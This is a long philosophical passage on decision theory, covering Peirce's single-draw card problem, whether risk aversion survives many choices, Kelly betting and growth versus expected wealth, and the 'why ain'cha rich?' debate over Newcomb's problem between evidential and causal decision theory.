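Someone who will choose only once has no series of choices to accept or refuse. In *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and one black, and the other holds 25 black and one red. A red card sends him to eternal bliss, and a black card to everlasting misery. He should obviously draw from the mostly red pack, but it is much less obvious why, given that he will draw only once.

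The case troubled Peirce because he thought that probabilities belong to kinds of inference that people can repeat indefinitely. On that view, "25 in 26" describes how often draws from the red pack would succeed in a long series. But the man will draw only once. If he gets the black card, he will have no later draws to make up for it, and it will be little comfort that most draws in a long series would have been red.

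Everyone should choose the same pack, whatever their attitude to risk, because there are only two outcomes and that pack makes the better one more likely. The only dispute is about why that choice is right.

Peirce answered that the man must not care only about himself. A person faces only a finite number of risks in his life, so even thousands of choices do not guarantee that his average result will match the probabilities. But many other people face risks too, and the whole community's inferences may continue without limit. If the man identifies his interests with those of this community, his single draw is part of a long run, and drawing from the red pack is the policy that serves the community. Peirce accepted that reasoning about probabilities therefore rests on a kind of unselfishness.

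This seems to give the man the wrong reason. Even if he were perfectly selfish, or knew he was the last person alive, he would still be a fool to draw from the black pack, and his mistake would have nothing to do with other people. A community doesn't solve the problem either unless it is infinite, since a million people can also have bad luck, although they are much less likely to than one person.

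Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, conclude that a good bet is one that will *probably* make money, or more generally one with the highest expected utility by the objective probabilities, and that there is nothing more to add. They don't define a good bet as one that will make money, because good bets sometimes lose. They also don't define it as one that would make money over a long series, because any finite series can be unlucky too. An infinite series might be safe, at least for those who define probabilities as frequencies in such a series, but nobody is going to bet forever.

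Beebee and Papineau argue that the right probability to act on is the one relative to what the agent knows about the situation. This answers the objection that the top card of a shuffled pack is already red or black, so its probability of being red is 1 or 0. In their example, a machine makes two kinds of device at random in equal numbers. One kind prints "heads" with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2. You have one of these devices but can't tell which kind, and Alma offers you £2 against your £1 that it will print "heads". Dorinda gets the same offer on a device that she knows has a probability of 0.5. If yours is the second kind, you can expect to get back only 60p for your pound. Even so, your bet is as good as hers, because each of you has an expected repayment of £1.50 given what you know. Similarly, the man with the packs knows only how many cards of each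 colour there are, and relative to that knowledge the probability of red is 25/26.

On this view, long-run success is a sign that a bet is good, not what makes it good. The probabilities that recommend the red pack for one draw also make it likely that a thousand such draws would go well. Beebee and Papineau admit that readers may be surprised that the explanation stops here. It at least gives the selfish man a reason that applies to him.

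Peirce's man can pick the pack that is more likely to give him the better outcome. The agent choosing between the ticket and the dollar must weigh a 10% chance of a large gain against a 90% chance of a small loss. She may agree that the probability of the gain is 0.1 and still keep the dollar because she dislikes risk. Beebee and Papineau assume that she should maximise expected utility, but that assumption does not settle how averse to risk she may be.

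### Does risk aversion survive a lifetime of choices?

Philosophers have recently used the long run to argue that a dislike of risk should make almost no difference to what people do. In this dispute, *value* is how good an outcome is, in dollars won or people cured, while *utility* may also reflect an attitude to risk. Expected value theory is neutral towards risk, but expected utility theory allows for risk aversion if utility rises more and more slowly as value increases, as the square root of value does.

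Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for it differently. The value of an option is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement on that outcome, weighted by r(p). Here *p* is the probability of doing at least that well, and *r* is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is smaller than *p*, the agent gives less weight to improvements that she might not get.

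Take an agent for whom r(p) = p³. She values Verbeek's ticket at 0.1³ × $100, or 10 cents, so she keeps the dollar. But suppose that she has to choose between four tickets and four dollars. The probability of at least one win is 0.3439 and the probability of at least two is 0.0523. More wins than that are too unlikely to matter, so the four tickets are worth about

$100 × (0.3439³ + 0.0523³) = $4.08.

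She prefers the tickets. With four choices to make she agrees with expected value theory, although with one she does not.

People make risky choices throughout their lives. When the stakes are small and the choices are many, a risk-averse agent will usually prefer the plan of always taking the option with the higher expected value. If she is resolute in McClennen's sense, meaning that she sticks to the plan that was best at the outset, she will choose as a risk-neutral person would. Thoma argued in 2019 that this happens so often that Buchak's theory is no real alternative to expected value theory. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, sets out Thoma's argument and extends it to risk-averse versions of expected utility theory.

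The argument relies heavily on the agent being resolute. Suppose the agent with the cubed probabilities faces her four choices one at a time, and makes each one in light of what she expects to do later. At the fourth choice she will compare one ticket with one dollar, and keep the dollar. Foreseeing this, at the third she compares a ticket plus a certain dollar with two certain dollars. The extra dollar is on both sides, so it makes no difference to her, and she turns down the ticket again. The same reasoning applies at the second choice and the first. She ends up with $4, although she would rather have had the four tickets.

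Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, regards this sort of result as a reason to be resolute. If someone can easily carry out a plan, and prefers it to what she will get by deciding case by case, it seems irrational for her not to carry it out. One objection is that by the last choice the rest of the series is over, and she has every reason of her own to keep the dollar. Zhao answers that a person who will not endure the discomfort of exercise for her future health is failing to treat that future self as herself, and that an agent who abandons her long-term plan makes a similar mistake. The comparison is not quite fair, because exercise benefits a later self, whereas no later self gains from the agent's sticking to the plan when she takes her last ticket.

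Zhao discusses moral choices, including one about an outbreak that has infected 1,000 people. One treatment has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the certain 400. If 100 disease agencies each face a choice like this and the results are independent, there is only a 2.8% chance that taking the gamble every time will save no more people than choosing the safe treatment every time. Because risk-averse people give extra weight to such unlikely disasters, Zhao rests his case on a theorem by Stephen Ross rather than on that figure. The theorem shows that an expected utility maximiser will accept a long enough series of independent gambles, each with a positive expected value, even if she would refuse each gamble alone. Among other conditions on the series, no single gamble can swamp the rest, and her utility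 must not fall exponentially or faster as her losses grow.

That last condition excludes the agent in Samuelson's section whose utility was −e^(−x). Zhao thinks anyone with this utility function is extraordinarily risk-averse, and he is right, since the agent would rather lose $690 for certain than take a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $1,400.

Zhao has a second argument for extending the case for maximising expected value from a series of choices to a single one. Zhao argues that an official who will face only one outbreak should follow the rule she would want everyone in such situations to follow, which is to maximise expected value. The official could object that the other officials will do whatever they do, and that given their choices she would still rather play safe. Zhao replies that the official would then be making an unjustified exception of herself. This is close to Peirce's idea that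 a single draw belongs to a community's long run, but Zhao offers it as a moral principle, so it gives a selfish man with two packs of cards no reason to comply.

Wilkinson accepts much of the mathematics but denies that it defeats risk aversion. His main example is a choice between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people, so the expected numbers cured are 1 and 1.01. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain cure unless she faces the choice more than 2,540 times. If her utility is the logarithm of one more than the number cured, she needs at least 5,060 repetitions before she prefers the gamble. Someone who donates every month for fifty years faces the choice only 600 times. For any finite number of choices, a sufficiently risk-averse agent would still prefer the certain cure.

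Wilkinson reports that 11 repetitions are enough for Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² to favour the gambles, but this must be a slip. By his formula, 11 gambles are worth about 1.1 cures, while taking the safe option 11 times is worth 11. The gambles are not worth more than the safe option until there are more than 300,000 repetitions. The correction helps his case, since nobody donates that often.

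However, his figures for the square root and the logarithm assume that nothing else in the world has value. If the square-root agent also counts 3,000 people whom others have already cured, she prefers the gamble even when she faces it only once, because her utility curve is almost straight beyond that point. How long risk aversion lasts therefore depends heavily on how much existing value she counts. Buchak's theory with dollars or cures as utilities does not depend on this, because adding the same certain amount to every outcome never changes the ranking of the options.

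Wilkinson's general result for expected utility also needs a repair. He claims that any agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with what she has must eventually agree with expected value theory. Consider an agent whose utility is x − e^(−x), with *x* again in hundreds of dollars. She becomes less risk-averse as she gets richer, so the result should apply to her. One of Samuelson's bets has an expected utility of 0.5 − 1.427 = −0.927 for her, which is better than the −1 she gets by declining. Two bets have an expected utility of 1 − 2.036 = −1.036, so she refuses them, and she refuses every longer series as well. Samuelson's colleague does the reverse, refusing one bet but accepting a long series. Ross's condition correctly excludes her, because whether she eventually agrees with expected value theory depends on how fast her utility falls when she loses.

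The exceptions that matter most to Wilkinson are decisions with very high stakes. However many ordinary choices an agent has ahead of her, some decision is large enough that they cannot dilute its risk, and a moderately risk-averse theory will then disagree with expected value theory. He mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's to research new breeds of wheat. Agents who are not resolute will also become cautious again as their last choices approach. Wilkinson notes that this matches the usual advice to hold safer investments near retirement.

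Zhao concedes both exceptions but replies that expected value still wins in almost all the decisions people make. Thoma holds that a theory which matches expected value theory on small gambles is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson answers that nobody would reject utilitarianism or Kantian ethics merely because the two agree about most everyday decisions. Wilkinson's argument is stronger, because if Truman was entitled to be cautious, the thousands of small choices in the rest of his life gave him no reason to ignore the risk in that one decision.

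## When gains multiply: average wealth, growth and ruin

An agent who buys one of Verbeek's tickets every week can win as much after a bad month as after a good one. In many gambles and investments, though, people stake their winnings again, so what they can win next depends on what they have left. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives an extreme case in which someone starts with £1 and may bet everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads triples her money and tails leaves her with nothing.

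Each bet multiplies her wealth by 1.5 on average, so if her utility is simply money, she should always accept. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 1.5¹⁰, or about £58. But she has money left only if all ten tosses land heads, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Out of 1,024 such players, we should expect one to have £59,049 and the rest to have nothing.

The trouble comes from reinvesting the money, as an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. A startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. An investor who puts all her money into one such startup after another has about a 1 in 10 million chance of having anything left after ten rounds. Suppose instead that she receives a fresh £100,000 every year, invests it in a startup and puts aside whatever comes back. Her chance of at least one success in ten years is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or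 89%. One success pays £1 million, as much as she would have if she had kept all ten years' money in a bank without interest.

### The average player and the typical player

Average and typical results can come apart even if nobody ever loses everything. Take a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The expected factor is

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05,

so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. Someone who starts with $1,000 and plays 100 rounds has an expected wealth of $1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $131,500.

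But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is equivalent to a factor of √0.9, or about 0.95, per round. If she gets 50 of each, she ends up with $1,000 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about $5, which is the median result. She finishes with more than $1,000 only if she gets at least 56 heads, and the probability of that is 14%. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that she is ahead is about 1 in 7,000.

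The law of large numbers still applies, but to the logarithm of her wealth. Her final wealth is a product of factors, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The average logarithm per round therefore settles down to its expected value, which is

0.5 × ln 1.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.6 = −0.0527,

and e^(−0.0527) is the factor of 0.95 again.

More than half of the $131,500 comes from outcomes with 71 or more heads. Only about one player in 62,000 gets that many, and each ends up with over $1 billion. An estimate of expected wealth based on the records of a few hundred players would therefore usually be far too low.

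### How much to stake

The player can do better by staking only part of her wealth each time. While studying communication channels, Kelly (1956) worked out how large that part should be in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games early over a private wire and can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each message is correct only with probability *q*. Betting everything each time would maximise the gambler's expected wealth, but he would go broke with probability one if he continued indefinitely. Kelly found that if the gambler instead bets a fixed fraction of his wealth, it grows fastest when that fraction is 2*q* − 1. If the wire is right 60% of the time, he should bet a fifth of his wealth.

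The same method works for our coin. If the player stakes a fraction *f* and keeps the rest, heads multiplies her wealth by 1 + 0.5*f* and tails by 1 − 0.4*f*. Her long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm,

g(f) = 0.5 × ln(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5 × ln(1 − 0.4f).

At the maximum the slope is zero, so

0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f).

Multiplying out gives 0.5 − 0.2f = 0.4 + 0.2f, so f = 0.25. If she stakes a quarter of her wealth each round, heads multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and tails multiplies it by 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006, so she typically gains about 0.6% a round on a coin that would ruin her if she staked everything each time.

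If she stakes half, the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, which cancel exactly. With any fixed fraction above a half, her wealth will tend to zero in the long run, and with any fraction below a half it will grow without limit. These are the results after 100 rounds for a player who starts with $1,000:

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
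| An eighth | $1,865 | $1,595 | 82% |
| A quarter | $3,463 | $1,861 | 69% |
| A half | $11,814 | $1,000 | 46% |
| Everything | $131,501 | $5 | 14% |

Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, staking a quarter gives the highest median wealth, and staking an eighth gives the best chance of finishing ahead. All three measures are natural ways to understand "does best in the long run".

None of this applies if an agent cannot bet her winnings again. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, and concluded that the gambler should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. The agent with her weekly ticket is in the same position.

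### What growth-optimal betting achieves

Kelly claimed that his gambler would eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who staked a different fixed fraction. He left open whether someone could do better by varying the fraction. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, showed that, in two senses, nobody can.

One result is that, in a favourable game, another strategy may reach a target fortune in fewer rounds on average than the growth-optimal one, but any such advantage shrinks to zero as the target grows. The other is that, with probability one, the ratio of a rival's wealth to the growth-optimal player's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. If the rival's strategy does not become close to the growth-optimal one, the ratio goes to zero. Breiman assumed independent rounds with the same odds, but *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition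 Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) removes that restriction for an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth given what she knows at each stage.

These results are about the limit, but the difference shows up quite soon. If one player stakes all their wealth on each of 100 tosses and another stakes a quarter of theirs on the same tosses, the first ends up richer only if at least 59 land heads, which has a probability of about 4%.

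Breiman also considered players with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed target, for whom a different strategy is generally best. Suppose a player has $1,000 and one toss left, and needs $1,500 for an operation. Staking everything gives her an even chance of getting the money, while staking a quarter gives her no chance.

### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it determined how he should invest. He explained why in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), a paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable. It grants that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat him if they play for long enough. But an expected utility maximiser does not care about the chance of ending up ahead of someone else.

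A player who is neutral towards risk prefers to stake everything, because the expected value is $131,501, compared with $3,463 for staking a quarter. She knows that she will probably end up poorer than the player who stakes a quarter, but in the unlikely cases where she ends up richer, she is so much richer that she thinks the risk is worth taking. She still prefers to stake everything in a longer game, because although her chance of being ahead shrinks, the expected value of staking everything grows by about 3.7% per round relative to that of staking a quarter.

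The objection works equally well for a cautious player, so it can't be dismissed on the grounds that few people are neutral towards risk when the stakes are high. Suppose her utility is −1/*w*, where *w* is her final wealth. She does best by staking about an eighth of her wealth in every round, however many rounds there are. She too will almost certainly fall behind the player who stakes a quarter, but she accepts this because bad results matter so much to her. It is hard to see what mistake she is making.

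Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule as an investment strategy but concedes that Samuelson's points are correct. He illustrates the danger by simulating 1,000 runs of 700 bets, where each bet pays back an average of $1.14 per dollar staked. Starting with $1,000, players who followed Kelly's rule had a median final wealth of $17,269, but they failed to make a profit in 130 runs and finished the worst one with $18. Players who staked half as much had a lower median of $8,043, but they failed to make a profit in 46 runs and finished the worst one with $145.

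Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thinks it fair to say that one portfolio does better than another in the long run if it will eventually overtake the other and stay ahead for ever. Markowitz adds that an investor with a finite life need not choose that portfolio for this reason. Kelly made a similar point in 1956, writing that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

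### Should time averages replace expected utility?

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) argues that economists have been using the wrong average. The factor of 1.05 is an average over many players who each toss the coin once, while 0.95 is the factor per toss by which one player's wealth changes over a long run of tosses. Physicists call a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time equals its expected value. In the multiplying game, the change in a player's wealth is not ergodic, but the change in its logarithm is.

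Peters proposes that people should maximise the average growth of their wealth over time. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth if gains multiply, and the expected gain if they add up. We can then explain why someone refuses to stake everything on our coin without assuming that she especially dislikes risk, since she can see that she would go broke. Peters also points out that Pascal and Fermat, who made expected value central, were trying to assess people's prospects fairly, not to advise gamblers.

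Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang published a reply in *Nature Physics*, where Peters had made his case. They trace his work to elementary misunderstandings, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020). Expected utility theory does not need the two averages to be equal. A theorist can treat all 100 tosses as one large gamble and list every possible final fortune, which already includes the effect of compounding. She then weighs the utility of each fortune by its probability. If a player's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she maximizes expected utility by staking a quarter, as Peters recommends.

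Peters adds a reason to use the logarithm that does not depend on anybody's tastes. But it is a good reason only for someone who wants the fastest growth over an unlimited time, and the player who needs $1,500 after one toss has a different goal. The economist John Kay and his co-author Matthew Ford conclude that growth-optimal approaches are not full theories of decision-making on their own, and this seems right.

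Peters's idea also leads to a prediction about behaviour, which David Meder and colleagues tested in Copenhagen. They had the same volunteers choose between gambles in a game where gains added up and in one where they multiplied. The volunteers were more averse to risk when gains multiplied, and their choices came close to those that would maximise growth. The group was small, however, and the result concerns how people do choose, which would be evidence about how they *ought* to choose only if we already had reason to think they were choosing well.

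### Steady gains and hidden ruin

So far we have assumed that the players know the odds. Someone who judges a rule by its track record often doesn't know them, and compounding makes that ignorance more dangerous. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026; Larry Samuelson, not Paul) describes a stock that gains 10% in 95% of periods and loses 80% in the other 5%. We can compare an investor who puts everything into this stock with one who earns a guaranteed 4% each period.

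After ten periods, there is a 60% chance that the stock has not crashed. If it hasn't, the first investor has multiplied her money by 2.59 and the second by only 1.48. Her record looks better in every period, and nothing in it suggests that she was taking a risk. Yet her typical growth factor is

1.1^0.95 × 0.2^0.05 = 1.01,

so over a long enough time she will gain about 1% a period, much less than her rival. After a single crash, it takes her 17 good periods to get back to where she was.

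The likelihood ratio shows that her good record is only weak evidence that the stock never crashes. If we start out thinking it equally likely that the stock never crashes and that it crashes 5% of the time, ten good periods raise the odds in favour of "never" to only 1 / 0.599, or about 1.7 to 1. It takes 59 good periods in a row to reach odds of 20 to 1. A stock that became worthless in a crash, instead of losing 80%, would have exactly the same record until the first crash. The investor would then have nothing left to invest, so the only records still running would belong to people lucky enough not to have met a crash yet.

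A longer record helps to show the odds, but it may still reveal little about what matters most to an expected utility maximiser. Eden and colleagues study investors who would stake the same share of their wealth however rich they were. They prove that over a long horizon, such an investor's expected utility usually depends almost entirely on an unusual proportion of good and bad periods, which a long track record will almost certainly not have. That proportion is unusually lucky, like the 71 heads, if she is less averse to risk than someone with logarithmic utility, and unusually unlucky if she is more averse.

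The two investors could know all the odds and still disagree about which of them follows the more successful rule, because their disagreement would be over how much a small chance of great wealth is worth. The stock's expected factor is 0.95 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.055, which is higher than 1.04. The first investor therefore does better by expected wealth, although the second does better by long-run growth.

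The choice of measure hardly mattered with the weekly tickets, because over enough weeks the agent who took them had a higher average, a higher median and a better chance of being ahead than her neighbour. When gains multiply, anyone who judges decision theories by long-run success has to choose a measure, and that choice is partly normative. Scoring everyone by growth rate treats them as if they all had logarithmic utility, so a player who values money differently will look irrational merely for pursuing her own goals. We could avoid this by scoring each player by her own expected utility, but then maximising expected utility comes out best by definition, and its success is no longer independent evidence that it is the right rule.

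## Comparing the followers of rival theories fairly

The choice of success measure hardly matters in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers win far more on average, and the median one-boxer wins $1,000,000 while the median two-boxer wins $1,000. Two-boxers can't blame bad luck, because everyone could have foreseen this result. To deny that it counts against their theory, they have to object to the comparison.

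The one-boxers' argument, known as "why ain'cha rich?", goes like this:

1. People who follow EDT can expect to end up richer in Newcomb's problem than people who follow CDT.
2. The two groups face the same problem, with the same goals, options and information.
3. If the followers of one theory can expect to end up richer than the followers of another in the same problem, that is a reason to prefer the first theory.
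4. So Newcomb's problem gives us a reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

Greene quotes a version of the third premise from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, who says only that the expected riches are a "prima facie" reason, which other reasons might outweigh. Two-boxers accept the first premise. Even those who grant that success can count in a theory's favour usually reject the second, because they think the two groups had different chances.

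### Money that was never on offer

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. The opaque box was already empty when a typical two-boxer reached it, so the most she could get was $1,000, and she got it. A typical one-boxer could have had $1,001,000 but left $1,000 behind. Lewis quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded. He prefers the word "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before anyone chooses.

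This moral assumes that one-boxing is irrational. Lewis wondered whether both camps could accept a neutral version, that a good enough predictor can enrich irrational agents whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded that they could not, and gave a proof. Imagine a predictor who announces that the opaque box will contain the million if and only if the agent is predicted to make the irrational choice according to EDT.

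- Suppose that choice is one-boxing. Then one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it, and it isn't irrational after all.
- Suppose it is two-boxing. Then two-boxing is excellent evidence of the million, and EDT recommends that.
- Suppose the two choices tie. Then neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. But in that case two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so they don't tie.

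No such predictor can exist, so a follower of EDT can never be sure, while choosing, that the choice she thinks irrational is the one that brings the riches, whereas a follower of CDT can. Lewis called the result a "standoff", in which two-boxers can consistently hold that their poverty proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently hold that it proves a great deal.

### Equal opportunities

We can make the two-boxers' complaint more precise by sorting the players according to what was in the opaque box.

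| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $1,000,000 (90% of them) | $0 (10%) |
| Two-boxers | $1,001,000 (10% of them) | $1,000 (90%) |

In each column the two-boxers do $1,000 better. They do worse overall only because most of them are in the right-hand column. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse rate overall. It would be unfair to judge that hospital by its overall rate, and two-boxers think it equally unfair to judge them by their overall winnings.

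Gallow credits Ian Wells with the idea that a fair comparison must give both sides the same opportunities. In Gallow's dialogue, Chloe the two-boxer tries to do this by putting both players in the same long series of games, with the million there equally often for each. Erica the one-boxer objects by reminding her of another game, in which the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors, one black and one white, it expects the player not to open. The predictor is right 80% of the time, so someone who always opens the black door finds the money in 20% of the games and averages $20 a game.

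A rival who plays exactly the same series of games and always opens the white door averages $80, because the money is behind it in 80% of them. If this showed that opening black is irrational, the same reasoning would show that opening white is irrational too, and there are only two doors. The comparison goes wrong because putting the money in the same places for both players means that the predictor is right about the first player 80% of the time and about the rival only 20% of the time, which is hardly fair either.

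Chloe therefore stops trying to put both players into one series. She compares what each player made with what that player could have made in their own series by choosing differently. In the notation used for EDT and CDT, the wealth that an act A creates is

W(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × [u(A, S) − u(the alternative, S)].

With $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing creates −$1,000 and two-boxing creates $1,000. One-boxers hold more money, but on Chloe's view they owe it to the predictor and have thrown some of it away. In the door game each choice creates

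0.8 × (0 − 100) + 0.2 × (100 − 0) = −$60,

so she may open either. Her conclusion is that wealth created, not wealth held, is the sign of a rational chooser.

Erica tests this with a third game. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and otherwise nothing. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so people who take X average $10 and people who take Y average $20. The wealth that each choice creates is

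W(X) = 0.9 × (0 − 20) + 0.1 × (100 − 20) = −$10

W(Y) = 0.1 × (20 − 0) + 0.9 × (20 − 100) = −$70.

Chloe accepts that X is the rational choice, although those who take it can expect to end up with half as much. Gallow has shown that two-boxers can connect rationality with the long run. But the connection depends on what a player *would* have made by acting differently while the predictor's forecast stayed the same, which one-boxers think is irrelevant. The proposal also will not satisfy someone who only wants to know which rule will leave her with more money.

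### Two cases in which EDT's followers end up poorer

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, turned the taunt around with a case about baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and a bettor must back one team or the other at these odds:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Back the Yankees | win $1 | lose $2 |
| Back the Red Sox | lose $1 | win $2 |

Before each bet, someone completely reliable tells her whether she is going to win it, but not which team will win. If she hears that she will win, backing the Red Sox means $2 and backing the Yankees means $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox cost her $1 and the Yankees $2. Either way, EDT recommends the Red Sox. Over a long season its followers average

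0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

a game. A follower of CDT reasons that her bet has no influence on the game, backs the Yankees, and averages a gain of $0.70. Everyone could have foreseen this too.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Sorting the bettors as we sorted the players shows the force of the second objection. Among those who hear that they will win, EDT's followers make $2 and CDT's make $1. Among those who hear that they will lose, EDT's followers lose $1 and CDT's lose $2. EDT's followers do better in both groups, and worse overall only because they hear bad news nine times in ten. A bettor who has just heard the news should surely compare herself with others who heard the same news.

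It is also unclear whether CDT's followers would collect their 70 cents. At these odds, backing the Yankees is worthwhile only if their probability of winning is above two-thirds. If someone expects to back the Yankees and then hears that she will lose her bet, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, so it is no longer clear that she should back the Yankees.

The baseball case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with the sides swapped. One-boxers have a principle for sorting people in the first case and not the second, though it may look as if they do so only when it suits them. The principle, which Gallow has Erica state and credits to Arif Ahmed, is that two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, goals and evidence. What a bettor has heard is part of her evidence, but the contents of a closed box are not. Wells later described a problem in which, he argued,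 EDT's followers end up poorer even though everybody has the same opportunities. Ahmed replied that it was not such a problem.

Ahmed's principle runs into a problem when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills them in the same way as before, but the agent sees the contents before she chooses. Her choice is then no longer evidence about whether the million is there, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Their followers usually find $1,000 and an empty box. People who would leave the $1,000 behind whatever they saw usually find the million, so they can object to both theories that their followers end up poorer.

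EDT's followers can reply that those people saw something different and so faced a different choice. This reply is very similar to the one Lewis gave for the two-boxers, and it is consistent with his proof, which concerned what an agent can be sure of when she chooses. But before she sees the boxes, a follower of EDT can predict that she will probably get only $1,000. Greene concludes that winning in the ordinary Newcomb problem does not vindicate EDT, because its success does not carry over to this one.

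### Decision problems as experiments

Greene thinks we should test decision theories the way a pharmacist tests medicines. A pharmacist changes the treatment (the independent variable), measures what happens to the disease (the dependent variable), and keeps other influences from interfering. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, with the agent's success as the dependent variable.

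He finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name a side of a coin, and both win a prize if they name the same one. Standard game theory gives no reason to favour heads over tails, so players who followed it would choose at random and win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so players win more than half the time. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whatever explains its success.

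One obstacle is that decision problems describe what an agent believes, and we can't run an experiment on a belief. Nozick's agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, but that confidence could be misplaced, so we can't infer from it what anyone will win. Greene's solution has three steps.

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem requires, including the probabilities and what she thinks causes what.
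2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are correct. If she is 90% confident in the predictor, then the predictor is right 90% of the time.
3. Work out the average results of different acts, or of different theories, in that situation.

Anyone who says that one-boxers tend to be richer has already taken the second step, perhaps without noticing. That step may be impossible for some problems, but Greene thinks this is no reason to ignore the results for problems where it is possible.

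The alternatives in the third step explain the dispute over Newcomb's problem. If we vary the *act* and hold fixed everything it does not cause, including the forecast, two-boxing always earns $1,000 more. If we vary the *theory*, we must let the forecast change, because the predictor responds to the kind of agent in front of the boxes, so people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million. On Greene's account, both camps can agree completely about what causes what, but they disagree about whether the independent variable is the act or the theory.

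He also describes a third experiment, for followers of EDT, that varies the act and holds fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. This experiment measures a correlation rather than a causal effect, but people who think correlations are what matter won't see that as a flaw.

The three experiments also differ over the *smoking lesion*. Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking is strongly correlated with cancer, but only because a certain condition makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking itself does no harm. Almost everyone thinks that she should smoke. Greene explains this by saying that neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the condition. If we gave half of the population a theory that recommends smoking and the other half a theory that forbids it, both halves would get cancer equally often, but only the first would enjoy smoking.

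| What the experiment varies and holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies acts, holds fixed what they don't cause | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Varies acts, holds fixed what they give no evidence about | One box | Two boxes | Don't smoke (disputed) |
| Varies theories, holds fixed what they don't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

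The disputed entry depends on whether smoking would be bad news for Susan. Some defenders of EDT say that if she already feels the urge to smoke, she learns nothing more about her health by giving in to it, so she may as well smoke.

Greene sets two conditions besides accurate beliefs. Agents must have unlimited powers of calculation, or we would partly be testing how easy a theory is to apply. The rewards must also not depend on which theory an agent holds, a condition he calls *theory-extensionality*. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, this shows nothing about the merits of CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu treatment would show nothing about whether the treatment works. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor looks for one-boxing, whichever theory leads to it. For the same reason, Greene denies that the predictor rewards people *for* being irrational.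 A predictor who searched for irrational people and paid them would pose a different problem.

An experiment comparing decision theories has to begin when the agent could first adopt one. If the predictor made the forecast before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene thinks that comparing people's winnings would then test whatever process produced those people, not how well they make decisions.

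In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) finds McClennen's resolute choice unsatisfactory because in Newcomb's problem the agent usually learns of the prediction too late to make a plan. He proposes instead that agents act on the plan that would have been best at the beginning, whether or not they ever made it.

The agent has to choose an act, so why should we vary theories? Greene answers that false beliefs, bad luck and limited abilities can all prevent people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if their rationality did too. Two-boxers can reply that this isn't odd in a world where a predictor penalizes rationality, since someone powerful enough can make almost any good quality a handicap.

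### Changing people's theories

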